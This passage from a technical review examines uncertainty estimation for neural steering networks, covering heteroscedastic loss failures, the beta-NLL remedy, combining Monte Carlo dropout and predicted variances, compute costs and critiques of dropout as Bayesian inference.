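For the frames in which the expert steered −3, 2 and 7 degrees, the best mean is 2 degrees. The squared residuals are 25, 0 and 25, which average 16.7, so the best standard deviation is about 4.1 degrees. For commands of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees, it is about 0.08 degrees. The second output therefore differs between the two cases, even though the frames are labelled only with the expert's commands and not with any measure of uncertainty.

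The result doesn't require the expert's commands to follow a Gaussian. Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression*, show that the best-fitting Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the true distribution, whatever that distribution's shape. The Gaussian's own shape can still be badly wrong, for example when the expert sometimes turns left and sometimes right.

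### What the variance absorbs

The expected squared residual has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[r^2] = \mathrm{Var}(y\mid x) + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]-\mu(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

The predicted variance that minimizes the loss is the variance of the expert's commands, which is aleatoric uncertainty, plus the squared error of the network's own mean. If the network outputs 5 degrees for frames with commands of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees, the best variance is $0.0067 + 9$, a standard deviation of about 3 degrees, even though the expert's commands barely varied. According to *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026), the predicted variance absorbs the total residual error and treats it as aleatoric.

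For some uses, the cause of the error hardly matters. A rule that slows the car when the steering error is likely to be large depends only on the error's predicted size. But someone who interprets the predicted error as noise in the data may conclude that the car needs a better camera, when a larger network or more training would have been enough.

The formula also applies only where there are training images. If every training image shows a highway, the loss does not constrain the variance predicted for a dirt track, which depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. In a one-dimensional test by Cervera and colleagues, a model with a very flexible output distribution was least uncertain outside the range of its training data.

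Kendall and Gal compared predicted variance on familiar and unfamiliar images, using networks that estimate depth from a single photograph. A network trained on the Make3D data set had an average predicted variance of 0.485 on Make3D's test images and 0.461 on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes it had never encountered. When they trained on only a quarter of Make3D, the figures were 0.506 and 0.388. In both cases the variance was lower on the unfamiliar images, whereas a warning signal should be higher on them.

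### Hard images can lose their influence

The predicted variance also affects how the network learns to steer. The derivative of the loss with respect to the mean is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2},$$

while half the squared error gives $\mu-y$. Images with a high predicted variance therefore have less influence on the mean. Kendall and Gal regard this as an advantage and call it learned attenuation, because it reduces the damage from wrong labels. On Make3D, learning the variance lowered the average relative depth error from 0.167 to 0.149, though the root-mean-square error stayed about the same (3.92 without it and 3.93 with it). For these experiments they used a version of the loss based on absolute instead of squared residuals.

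Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, describe how the heteroscedastic loss can reduce the influence of examples whose error is large because the network hasn't yet learned the pattern. Suppose the typical error is 0.01 on straight roads and 0.3 on sharp bends, and the predicted standard deviations have adapted to match. The size of the loss's derivative with respect to the predicted mean is then $0.01/0.01^2 = 100$ on a straight road and $0.3/0.3^2 \approx 3.3$ on a bend. A bend therefore has one-thirtieth as much influence as a straight road, whereas under squared error it would have 30 times as much. As predictions on straight roads improve, their variance shrinks and their influence grows further, so the bends may stay badly fitted.

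Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated this on a sine curve, $y = 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. A network trained with the heteroscedastic loss had still not fitted the curve after 10 million. It first found roughly the best straight line through the curve and raised its predicted variance to cover the residuals. It then began to fit the curve from one end, while the rest received less weight in training. The effect was like reducing the chance of drawing a training point from the badly fitted part from about $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$. No optimiser they tried brought the root-mean-square error below 0.1, ten times the noise level.

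Heteroscedastic loss can lead a network to neglect the most important examples. In ObjectSlide, a task in which a network predicts how an object moves after an agent acts on it, the loss led the network to assign high variance to some of the data and largely ignore it. Seitzer and colleagues found that these examples mattered most because they contained the non-trivial physical interactions. *Fully Heteroscedastic Count Regression with Deep Double Poisson Networks* (2024) describes the same risk for isolated training points, which a network can fit poorly and treat as noise. Driving data may pose the same risk, since most frames show nearly straight driving and few show an emergency swerve.

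### The beta-NLL remedy

Seitzer and colleagues counteract the weighting by multiplying each image's loss by a power of its predicted variance:

$$L_\beta = \bigl\lfloor \sigma^{2\beta}\bigr\rfloor\left(\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2\right).$$

The brackets mean that training treats the factor as a constant when it computes derivatives. They call this loss $\beta$-NLL, after the negative log-likelihood it modifies. The derivative with respect to the mean becomes $(\mu-y)/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. At $\beta = 0$ this is the original loss, and at $\beta = 1$ the mean trains exactly as it would under squared error, while the network still learns a variance. At $\beta = 0.5$, the value they recommend as a starting point, the derivative is the residual divided by the standard deviation. In the example with bends and straight roads, this derivative has size 1 for both, so they influence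 the mean equally.

The added factor changes only the size of each step, so the best variance for each input is still the expected squared residual. However, the factor makes the value of $L_\beta$ useless as a measure of quality, so Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring training with the original loss.

They compared the losses on small tabular data sets, robot dynamics and depth estimation. The table gives some of their results. A lower root-mean-square error (RMSE) and a higher log-likelihood are better.

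| Task | RMSE, original loss | RMSE, $\beta=0.5$ | RMSE, squared error | Log-likelihood, original loss | Log-likelihood, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (768 records) | 2.25 | 1.12 | 0.92 | −3.22 | −2.41 |
| Yacht (308 records) | 1.22 | 2.35 | 0.78 | −2.86 | −2.47 |
| ObjectSlide | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0068 | 7.97 | 9.28 |
| Robot arm, pick and place | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00103 | 18.72 | 24.68 |
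| Depth from images (NYUv2) | 0.3854 | 0.3789 | 0.3776 | −4.52 | −7.50 |

The gains are large on the two dynamics tasks, where $\beta$-NLL also has a slightly lower error than plain squared error. But across twelve tabular data sets, squared error was the most accurate method or statistically tied for most accurate on all twelve, compared with seven for $\beta$-NLL with $\beta = 0.5$ and five for the original loss.

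On depth estimation, the task in the table closest to camera-based steering, $\beta$-NLL reduced the error by less than 2% and made the log-likelihood worse. A steering engineer would therefore have to test both losses instead of assuming that $\beta = 0.5$ is better.

Seitzer and colleagues also tried losses based on Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian and so penalises a large error less when the predicted spread is too small. On the pick-and-place task, one of these losses gave a higher log-likelihood (30.44 compared with 24.68) but also a higher error (0.00117 compared with 0.00096). *DeepUQ* (2024) tried constant values of $\beta$ and several schedules that lowered it during training, and settled on $\beta = 0.5$.

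### Does the failure occur in large networks?

Jordahn and colleagues mostly did not find the failure in modern networks. When they predicted people's ages from photographs of faces, the average error was 4.88 years with squared error, 4.86 with the original heteroscedastic loss and 4.87 with $\beta$-NLL. They trained every network until its mean stopped improving on held-out data. They suspect that other researchers may have stopped training when the validation likelihood was best, while the mean was still poor.

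Stopping too early can't explain the result on the sine curve, because Seitzer and colleagues trained for 10 million updates. Network size might explain it, since Jordahn and colleagues studied networks with enough capacity to fit every training label, and Seitzer and colleagues' results on the curve tended to improve with larger networks.

*Halo* (2026) argues that learning the variance improves the point estimate, even for someone who doesn't need the variance. Some of Jordahn and colleagues' results fit this claim. The original loss lowered the average error from 0.308 to 0.291 on a data set of Californian house prices, but raised it slightly on several molecular properties. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) takes the opposite position for data sets in which some label values are rare. It attributes what it calls "optimization laziness" to the heteroscedastic loss, and proposes optimising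 the mean and the variance separately. Steering angles are a natural example of labels with rare values.

### Variances that shrink towards zero

Jordahn and colleagues found a different failure. A large network can fit its training labels almost perfectly, including their noise. With $r = 0$ the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}s$, which has no minimum, so training keeps lowering $s$ and the variance approaches zero. The errors on new images are not zero, so the network is badly overconfident there. The second output learns the size of the error on the training images, which can be much smaller than the error on the road.

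In Jordahn and colleagues' experiments, the variances often still ranked the examples correctly, and a single scaling factor fitted on held-out data corrected much of the miscalibration. *f-Cal* (Bhatt, Mani and colleagues, 2021) reports overconfidence in robot perception as well. Its object detector, trained with the heteroscedastic loss, gave small uncertainties to cars partly hidden by other objects. The paper's alternative adds a term that divides each residual in a batch by its predicted standard deviation and penalises the network if the results, taken together, don't look like draws from a standard Gaussian.

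Changing the weights on the mean does not solve this problem. On a task of inferring unknown parameters from data, *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested $\beta$-NLL with $\beta = 1$ and a loss that trains the mean on squared error alone. Both remained overconfident because they still fit the variance to the residuals of a mean trained on the same examples. $\beta$-NLL raised the log-likelihood by about 0.9, closing less than a tenth of the gap to a cross-fitting method.

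The direct remedy is to learn the variance from examples not used to fit the mean. Nix and Weigend did this in the 1990s with a shallow network, then trained the mean and variance jointly in a final phase. Jordahn and colleagues train the whole network on squared error, freeze it, and fit a simple variance output on held-out data. When predicting one molecular property, 200 held-out examples, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, were enough for this method to beat the jointly trained networks.

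A network trained only to predict the mean and then frozen may have discarded information that matters only for the variance. For instance, if glare makes the expert's commands more scattered without changing their average, the last layer may contain no information about it. Jordahn and colleagues therefore connected the variance output to intermediate layers, which generally worked better than using the last layer alone.

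The same difficulty may affect the "faithful" method, which *CAAL* (2026) describes alongside $\beta$-NLL. This method trains the mean and variance together but stops the variance's derivatives from reaching the shared layers, so the mean learns as if there were no variance output. In the age task, the faithful method had a test loss (lower is better) of 3.60, compared with 3.37 for the original loss, 3.32 for $\beta$-NLL and 3.25 for Jordahn and colleagues' method. Rescaling was applied to all the jointly trained methods. On the house prices, $\beta$-NLL did better than Jordahn and colleagues' method, with 0.434 against 0.519.

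### A test on steering angles

Cervera and colleagues tested the loss on steering itself. They used front-camera images and steering angles that Udacity, an online education company, had released for a self-driving challenge. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, from scratch and without altering or mirroring the images. Over ten runs, they compared three kinds of output:

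- A Gaussian with a constant variance had an average test loss of −2.00, with a standard error of 0.05.
- A Gaussian with a variance predicted for each image had −2.76, with a standard error of 0.09.
- A normalizing flow, which reshapes a simple distribution into a more complicated one and can have several peaks, had −2.91, with a standard error of 0.10.

The loss is the negative log-likelihood, so lower is better. Predicting the variance lowered it by 0.76, so the density at the expert's angle was typically about twice as high ($e^{0.76} \approx 2.1$). The flow lowered it by a further 0.15, which is not much larger than the standard errors, so this experiment gives only weak evidence that modeling steering requires more than a Gaussian.

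Part of the 0.76 gain may come from a poorly chosen constant variance. The constant-variance network had a mean squared error of 0.00079. If its variance had equalled that value, its loss would have been $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\times0.00079)+\tfrac{1}{2} \approx -2.15$, assuming the published figures include the constant $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$. Most of the gain, about 0.61, would then come from letting the variance change with the image.

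Cervera and colleagues don't report squared error for the other two outputs, so their results don't show whether learning the variance made the predicted angles worse, as Seitzer and colleagues' analysis suggests it might. Cervera and colleagues also caution that the data cover only a short period of human driving and that the frames are not independent samples. The better likelihood therefore applies to roads and conditions like those in the recordings.

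## How are the two variances combined, and can a vehicle compute them in time?

A steering network with both dropout and a variance output returns a steering command and a predicted variance on every pass. A rule that slows the car or hands over control needs a single variance for all $T$ passes. By the law of total variance, this is the variance of the $T$ commands plus the average of the $T$ predicted variances.

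### Adding the variances

Under mask number $t$, the network describes the command as a Gaussian with mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. The average of $y^2$ under that Gaussian is $\mu_t^2+\sigma_t^2$. If all masks count equally, the average of $y^2$ over the whole set is the average of these sums. Subtracting the square of the overall mean $\bar\mu$ leaves the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x) \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^2-\bar\mu^2}_{\text{dropout part}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2}_{\text{predicted part}} .$$

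Suppose five passes return steering commands of 0.10, 0.14, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the predicted variances average 0.0012. The mean command is 0.12. The squared deviations from it are 0.0004, 0.0004, 0.0016, 0 and 0.0016, which average 0.0008. Adding the two variances gives a total of 0.0020, or a standard deviation of about 0.045. If the combined distribution is roughly Gaussian, the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.21.

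It is easy to add standard deviations instead of variances by mistake, which would give 0.063 instead of 0.045. When a network outputs the log variance, it is also easy to average the logarithms before converting them to variances, which gives too small a result. For example, variances of 0.0004 and 0.0036 average 0.0020, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 0.0012.

### Are the parts epistemic and aleatoric?

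*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, uses the standard terms epistemic uncertainty for the dropout variance and aleatoric uncertainty for the predicted variance. The sum is valid whatever the two variances are called. The terms would be accurate only if the predicted variance reflected only the noise in the expert's commands, and the dropout variance shrank with more data and grew on unfamiliar roads.

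Training already mixes the two variances, because dropout is on while the network learns its variance output and each residual therefore includes the shift caused by that pass's mask. If the variance output doesn't depend on which mask is active, the best predicted variance for a familiar image is the sum of the noise variance, the squared error of the average command, and the dropout variance. Adding the dropout variance again at run time counts it twice. In the example, if similar training images also had a dropout variance of 0.0008, only 0.0004 of the predicted 0.0012 would come from other sources, and the total without double counting would be 0.0012 instead of 0.0020.

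*Multivariate Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019) adds the epistemic and aleatoric parts only at run time, provided that the epistemic part is small compared with the aleatoric part on the training data. Dropout may not meet this condition. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) trained networks on 1,000 points from a wavy curve whose noise grows from left to right. With a dropout rate of 0.25 and 20 passes, the dropout network overestimated epistemic uncertainty within the training range. Past the right-hand end of the data, the aleatoric estimates were unreliable. For example, deep ensembles (several separately trained networks) gave a constant value there although the true noise kept growing.

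Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, trained networks on between a tenth and all of the available data to predict Great Britain's wind power from the previous 24 hours. They compared DropConnect, which drops single weights instead of whole units, with deep ensembles and a method that learns a Gaussian for each weight. The epistemic variance fell as the training data grew, as it should. The aleatoric variance fell too, although more data of the same kind doesn't make the wind less variable. Chen and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since with little data the predicted variance also covers patterns that the network hasn't learned yet.

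They also point out that the split of the total depends on the sampling method. On data from one wind turbine, two of the methods assigned the variability at high wind speeds to noise, while the third probably assigned it to uncertainty about the weights. Changing the dropout rate would also shift the split.

Yi and Bessa (2025), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, simulated the deformation of a material 100 times for each test input, so they could compare the predicted noise with the real scatter, which is rarely possible. Networks that learned mean and variance together, including one with dropout, overestimated the aleatoric part, and this inflated the epistemic part as well. In a separate image task, where the test labels extended beyond the training range, both parts rose together on the unfamiliar images in jointly trained ensembles. The dropout network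 had convergence problems on the image tasks and isn't in that comparison, so the result is only indirect evidence about dropout in a camera-based controller.

The two parts also tend to rank inputs similarly. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the rank correlation between them was at least 0.78 for nearly all of nineteen methods. Some correlation is to be expected, because noisy examples are often less well represented in the training data and so are epistemically uncertain too, as *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of optical pulse measurements, notes. Driving into low sun, for example, is both noisy and fairly rare. But the same study maintains that the correlation should be low, and the correlations in the benchmark are mostly high.

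Error in the model can even be counted as aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues illustrate their warning about systematic error with an ensemble trained on a curve that was hard to learn at one end, where the data had almost no noise. The ensemble fit the curve poorly there, but its aleatoric estimate was high and its epistemic estimate was low.

Training the mean and variance separately may help. Yi and Bessa first train a network for the mean, then a second for the variance, and finally one that samples its weights while the variance is held fixed. With dropout as the sampling method, this lowered the root-mean-square error on seven of eight tabular data sets. On the material data, it improved the estimates of the mean and aleatoric uncertainty, but the epistemic intervals were narrower and contained the true value slightly less often.

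### The case for using only the total

A rule that needs only the size of the steering error can use the total variance, which avoids most of these problems. The total stays the same if training has moved some variance from one part to the other. Double counting makes the total too large, but an engineer can partly correct this by rescaling it on held-out driving data.

An experiment on estimating depth from indoor photographs gives some support for adding the two variances. In *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues compared dropout variance alone with the sum. Adding the predicted variance lowered the calibration error, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, from 0.094 to 0.058. It hardly changed how well the variance ranked the errors (the ranking error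 fell from 0.0601 to 0.0588). Shen and colleagues consider the overall benefit of the predicted variance small and suspect that the two variances overlap. But the better calibration is useful for a rule that depends on the actual width of the interval.

The total can also hide a rise in the dropout part. Kendall and Gal's depth networks predicted lower variance on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. If the dropout part in the steering example doubled to 0.0016 on an unfamiliar road while the predicted part halved to 0.0006, the total would rise only from 0.0020 to 0.0022. The network has to compute both parts anyway, so recording them separately needs no extra computation. A vehicle can reasonably set its speed from the total and still treat a jump in the dropout part as a reason for caution, provided nobody takes the parts as a diagnosis of what caused the uncertainty.

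### How many passes are enough?

The dropout part is an estimate from a random sample of masks, so it changes when the same image goes through again with new masks. For roughly Gaussian outputs, the standard error of a sample variance, relative to the true variance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{T-1}} .$$

The last column of this table gives the chance that the estimate comes out more than 50% too high, also for Gaussian outputs.

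| Passes | Relative error of the variance | Chance of exceeding 1.5 times the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 20% |
| 10 | 47% | 14% |
| 20 | 32% | 7% |
| 50 | 20% | 1.3% |
| 128 | 13% | 0.02% |

Suppose a controller hands over control whenever the dropout variance exceeds 1.5 times its normal value. With 10 passes and 20 frames a second, sampling error alone would push the variance over this threshold almost three times a second on an ordinary road. With 128 passes, it would do so about once in 4,000 frames. A controller with few passes therefore needs a higher threshold, an average over several frames, or both, but averaging delays the warning.

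The predicted part usually varies less because it is an average rather than a spread. In the five-pass example, a 71% error in the dropout part is about 0.0006, or 28% of the total. The formula for the total also divides by $T$, so the dropout part is on average only $(T-1)/T$ of what it should be, which is 20% too small at five passes and less than 1% too small at 128. Dividing by $T-1$ instead when computing the dropout part corrects this.

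The steering command is also noisy, since it is the mean of the same passes. In the example, its standard error is about 0.014, more than a tenth of the command, so the wheel would twitch slightly even if the image did not change. With 128 passes, the standard error falls to about 0.003. Using the same masks for every frame would stop the twitching caused by fresh masks, but the error from having only a few masks would remain.

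### Timings on a car and a desktop computer

Running the passes one after another would multiply the delay by $T$. The usual solution is to stack $T$ copies of the image into one batch, each with its own mask, so that a graphics processor can work on them in parallel. This shortens the delay as long as the processor has spare capacity, but it still takes $T$ times the arithmetic of a single pass.

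A system that Lee and colleagues presented in 2019 computed the total variance on board a one-fifth-scale car. An NVIDIA GeForce GTX 1050 ran 10 passes of each of three networks 20 times a second, or 600 passes a second, and the car followed the network with the lowest total variance. Two of the networks took camera images of 64 by 128 pixels and had about 30 million parameters each, while the third took seven values from the positioning system. At the expert's target speed of 5 metres per second, the car moved 25 centimetres between updates.

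In 2018, Michelmore and colleagues ran 128 passes per image on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i5-6600 processor and 16 GB of memory. They kept up with their driving simulator, which sent about 6 frames a second, so the computer ran about 768 passes a second. The slow simulator may have limited that rate, and their network was a variant of the much smaller PilotNet, so the rates don't show which computer was faster. The simulated car covered 1.1 metres between frames at about 15 miles per hour, and would cover 5 metres at a motorway speed of 30 metres per second.

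The two timings show that repeated passes were practical on ordinary hardware for small images and modest speeds, but they don't establish what a current vehicle computer can do with a current network. They also show a trade-off between update rate and sampling error. Lee and colleagues' sampling error was 47%, while Michelmore and colleagues' was 13% at less than a third of the update rate.

### Sampling only the last layers

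Everything before the first dropout layer is identical in every pass, so the computer can calculate it once and reuse it. If a tenth of the arithmetic comes after that point, 50 passes take as much computation as $0.9+50\times0.1=5.9$ full passes. PilotNet-style networks that drop units in the early convolution layers have little to reuse. Moving dropout to the last layers reduces the computation needed for sampling, but the estimate then ignores uncertainty in the earlier layers.

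To make the comparison fair, Shen and colleagues applied this shortcut to their dropout networks before timing them. In a network that labels the pixels of street scenes, dropout began partway through, and fifty passes with both variances took 2.1 seconds, 27 times as long as a single-pass network. In the depth network, dropout followed every convolution layer except the last, and the ratio was 46.

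### Distilling the samples into one pass

Those single-pass networks came from distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's outputs. The teacher is a trained dropout network, and the student has the same layers without dropout. For each training image, Shen and colleagues run the teacher five times and add random noise to each output, scaled to the teacher's predicted variance. The student learns to predict a mean and a log variance that make both the noisy outputs and the true label likely. Its single variance combines the dropout scatter and the predicted noise, so it reproduces only their total.

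For indoor depth, the time per image fell from 0.739 to 0.016 seconds, which raised the rate from about 1.4 to 62 images a second. The paper doesn't name the hardware, so the speedup is more useful to an engineer than the absolute times. The student had the same root-mean-square error as the teacher (0.548) and a slightly lower calibration error (0.051 compared with 0.058).

The teacher's predictions may vary too little between passes on images it was trained on, and a student trained on the same images would learn variances that are too small. Shen and colleagues therefore changed the brightness, contrast and colours of the images during the student's training. The student's calibration error on street scenes was 0.0029 with these changes and 0.0046 without them.

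Like any predicted variance, the student's may stay low on unfamiliar roads, but the available evidence is fairly encouraging. When Shen and colleagues left pedestrians and cyclists out of the training classes, the student's uncertainty rose more on them than the teacher's did. The student also did better than the teacher on street scenes from other cities. But both tests were of pixel labelling, and a steering network would need its own test on unfamiliar roads before the student replaced the sampled passes.

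## Does dropout variance measure what the network has not learned?

Sampled dropout passes, and the distilled student that replaces them, can warn of unfamiliar roads only if the teacher's dropout variance reflects epistemic uncertainty. If it does, the variance should shrink as the network learns from more driving data and grow on roads unlike those in the training recordings. Critics of Monte Carlo dropout dispute both expectations and the Bayesian derivation behind them. Only some of their objections have good replies.

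### More data, the same variance

Ian Osband argued in 2016 that at a fixed dropout rate the variance need not shrink as data accumulate. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, restate and correct his argument, using a model so simple that its variance has an exact formula. The model takes no image. It has $K$ weights, dropout keeps each with probability $p$, and the output is the sum of the kept weights. Training asks it to predict a list of $n$ numbers whose average is $\bar y$. If all the weights settle on the same value $w$, the squared error averaged over the masks is lowest at

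$$w = \frac{\bar y}{Kp+1-p}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \mathrm{Var} = Kp(1-p)\,w^2 = \frac{Kp(1-p)\,\bar y^2}{(Kp+1-p)^2}.$$

The data affect this variance only through the learned weight, which depends only on the average, so the number of examples and their scatter have no effect.

Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula with 500 weights and two data sets of 3,200 numbers. Both had an average of 10, but the standard deviation was 1 in one and 10 in the other. For comparison, the last column below, which is not in their paper, gives the variance $\sigma^2/n$ that a Bayesian with no strong prior opinion would assign to the average, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

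| Noise (standard deviation) | Dropout rate | Variance from the formula | Measured variance | $\sigma^2/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.249 | 0.031 |

The reference uncertainty rises a hundredfold from the quiet data to the noisy data, while the dropout variance rises by only 31% at the lower dropout rate and 16% at the higher one. At a rate of 0.2, dropout overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 190 on the quiet data and 2.4 on the noisy data. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the gap between formula and measurement to sampling noise, but with a million passes that noise should be well under 1%. More likely, the weights had not all converged to one value, and noisier labels spread them further apart.

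The argument also extends to deep networks. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove that copying every training example any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged for any architecture, as long as the dropout rate and the regulariser stay the same. They admit that the case is "somewhat contrived", but it is less so for driving, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. Ignoring copies may even help there, since a method that counted every frame as new evidence would soon become overconfident.

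The proof holds the regulariser fixed, but changing it as the Bayesian derivation requires would make the simple model's variance rise slightly with more data. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that for a fixed prior, the derivation requires weight decay to fall as the data set grows. Less weight decay allows a larger $w$, and the variance grows with $w^2$.

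### Letting the dropout rate fall

A better reply is to tune or learn the dropout rate. In the simple model with many weights, the variance is roughly $\frac{1-p}{p}\,\bar y^2/K$. Setting this equal to $\sigma^2/n$ gives a dropout rate of about 0.16% for the quiet data and 13.5% for the noisy data. Ten times as many examples should lower the rates to about 0.016% and 1.5%. A suitable rate exists for each data set, but nobody could guess it without knowing the noise and the amount of data.

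Learned dropout rates do fall with more data, as in the straight-line example described earlier. Gal and colleagues also trained networks with Concrete dropout on growing numbers of handwritten digits. The rates in the first two layers fell to zero, while those in the later layers changed little. The researchers also tested an agent that learns to balance a pendulum on a cart. As the agent gathered more episodes, the dropout rates and epistemic uncertainty of its model of the motion both fell. It earned the same reward as an earlier agent with a fixed dropout rate of 0.1.

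Osband's objection therefore applies mainly to fixed rates, which both Michelmore and colleagues and Amini and colleagues used in their steering networks. Learned rates have limits too. Osband and colleagues point out that Concrete dropout offers no guarantee on how fast the approximation improves or how far it remains from exact Bayesian inference. Each layer also has only one rate, shared by every image. If 99% of the training images show highways, those images largely determine the rates, and the network uses the same rates on a dirt track.

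The dropout rate may also matter less in larger networks, because training can adapt the weights to it. *Surrogate Modelling of Proton Dose with Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that the variance of one model for predicting radiation doses from proton beams hardly changed up to a dropout rate of about 0.67, then rose sharply. Adding dropout layers raised the variance throughout. Lowering the rate may therefore not shrink the variance, so an engineer should measure the variance after retraining.

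### Is the derivation Bayesian?

Gal and Ghahramani kept the divergence in their derivation finite by replacing dropout's isolated points with very narrow Gaussians. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) show that the ordinary divergence is undefined for the isolated points and ask whether replacing them with Gaussians makes sense.

Their answer is mostly favourable. As the Gaussians become narrower, the divergence grows without limit, but subtracting a suitable constant leaves a finite remainder:

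$$\mathrm{QKL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q}{p}\right],$$

where $q$ gives the probabilities of the isolated points and $p$ is the continuous density at those points. They call this the quasi-KL divergence. A different repair, which replaces the continuous prior with a fine grid of values, leads to the same expression. Its derivatives with respect to the weights match those of the objective that Gal and Ghahramani used, so dropout training does minimise something well defined.

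However, unlike the ordinary KL divergence, the quasi-KL divergence can have a nonzero minimum, and it doesn't give the usual bound on how well the whole model explains the data. Hron and colleagues suggest that this may be why engineers usually have to search for the prior's settings using validation data. They also leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL divergence gives a sensible approximation to the posterior.

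*Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) is about Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by random Gaussian noise instead of switching them off. The usual prior for Gaussian dropout has infinite total probability and generally doesn't lead to a valid posterior. The Gaussian prior that Gal and Ghahramani use for ordinary dropout doesn't have this problem.

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) conclude that it is not. They fitted noisy data from a curve that was a weighted sum of ten bell-shaped functions. Because the model is linear in its weights, they could calculate the exact posterior. Dropout can switch ten weights on or off in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways, and none of the resulting curves matched the true one. Dropout therefore gave the true curve zero probability, and its divergence from the exact posterior was infinite. The divergence was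 3.2 for a Gaussian with independent weights and 0.8 for the most flexible Gaussian they tried.

This result is weaker than it sounds. A deep ensemble of five networks would fail the same check, since it also puts all its probability on a few points. The spread of the predicted commands is what matters for control, and a finite set of networks can produce the right spread without including the true network.

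Their more serious objection is that dropout's random masks produce separate peaks in the predictive distribution even when the true posterior has only one. A single set of trained weights fixes the positions of all the peaks, so the many peaks that Gal and Ghahramani expected need not indicate a rich posterior. Le Folgoc and colleagues therefore suggest treating each weight as having an on-off switch with a prior probability of being on. Training finds one best value for the weights and never updates the switches. If turning off a weight ruined the steering, a proper Bayesian treatment would almost certainly leave it on, but dropout keeps turning it off as often as before. Concrete dropout partly answers this objection by fitting the probability to the data, though it learns one value per layer rather than one per switch.

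### Too confident between clusters

Foong and colleagues study the predicted variance itself, which avoids the argument about what counts as Bayesian. They prove that the dropout variance is a convex function of the input for any fully connected network with a single hidden layer of rectified linear units, provided that dropout acts on the hidden units but not on the inputs. The variance at any point on a straight line between two inputs therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at the two inputs.

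The proof is short. Write $a_i(x)$ for the input to hidden unit $i$ and $w_i$ for its output weight under random masks. Since the masks are independent,

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \text{const}.$$

Each $a_i(x)$ is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant. Rectifying and then squaring such a function gives a convex function, and a sum of convex functions is convex.

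For example, suppose the training inputs cluster around −1 and 1, and the hidden units output $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$. If dropout gives each output weight a variance of 0.04, the output variance is 0.04 at both clusters, 0.01 at 0.5 and zero at 0. The variance is therefore lowest in the middle of the gap, where there is no training data. For the variance to peak there, the network would need a unit that responds only in the middle, but a rectified unit's output keeps growing in the same direction once it becomes active. This limit comes from the form of the distribution, so no optimiser, prior or regulariser can remove it.

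Dropout's uncertainty differs from that of exact Bayesian inference. Foong and colleagues trained dropout networks with 50 hidden units on two separated clusters of data and compared them with a Gaussian process and a slow but accurate sampling method. Both of these methods were much less certain between the clusters than near them, while dropout was about equally confident in both places.

The theorem doesn't hold for deeper networks, because with two hidden layers some setting of the weights can approximate any continuous mean and variance as closely as desired. In practice, training didn't produce such settings. Between the clusters, dropout's standard deviation was often about a tenth of the Gaussian process's, and adding layers didn't help. Even when Foong and colleagues started from weights that already gave the right variance, training removed the rise in variance between the clusters.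 They conclude that the training objective is at least part of the cause.

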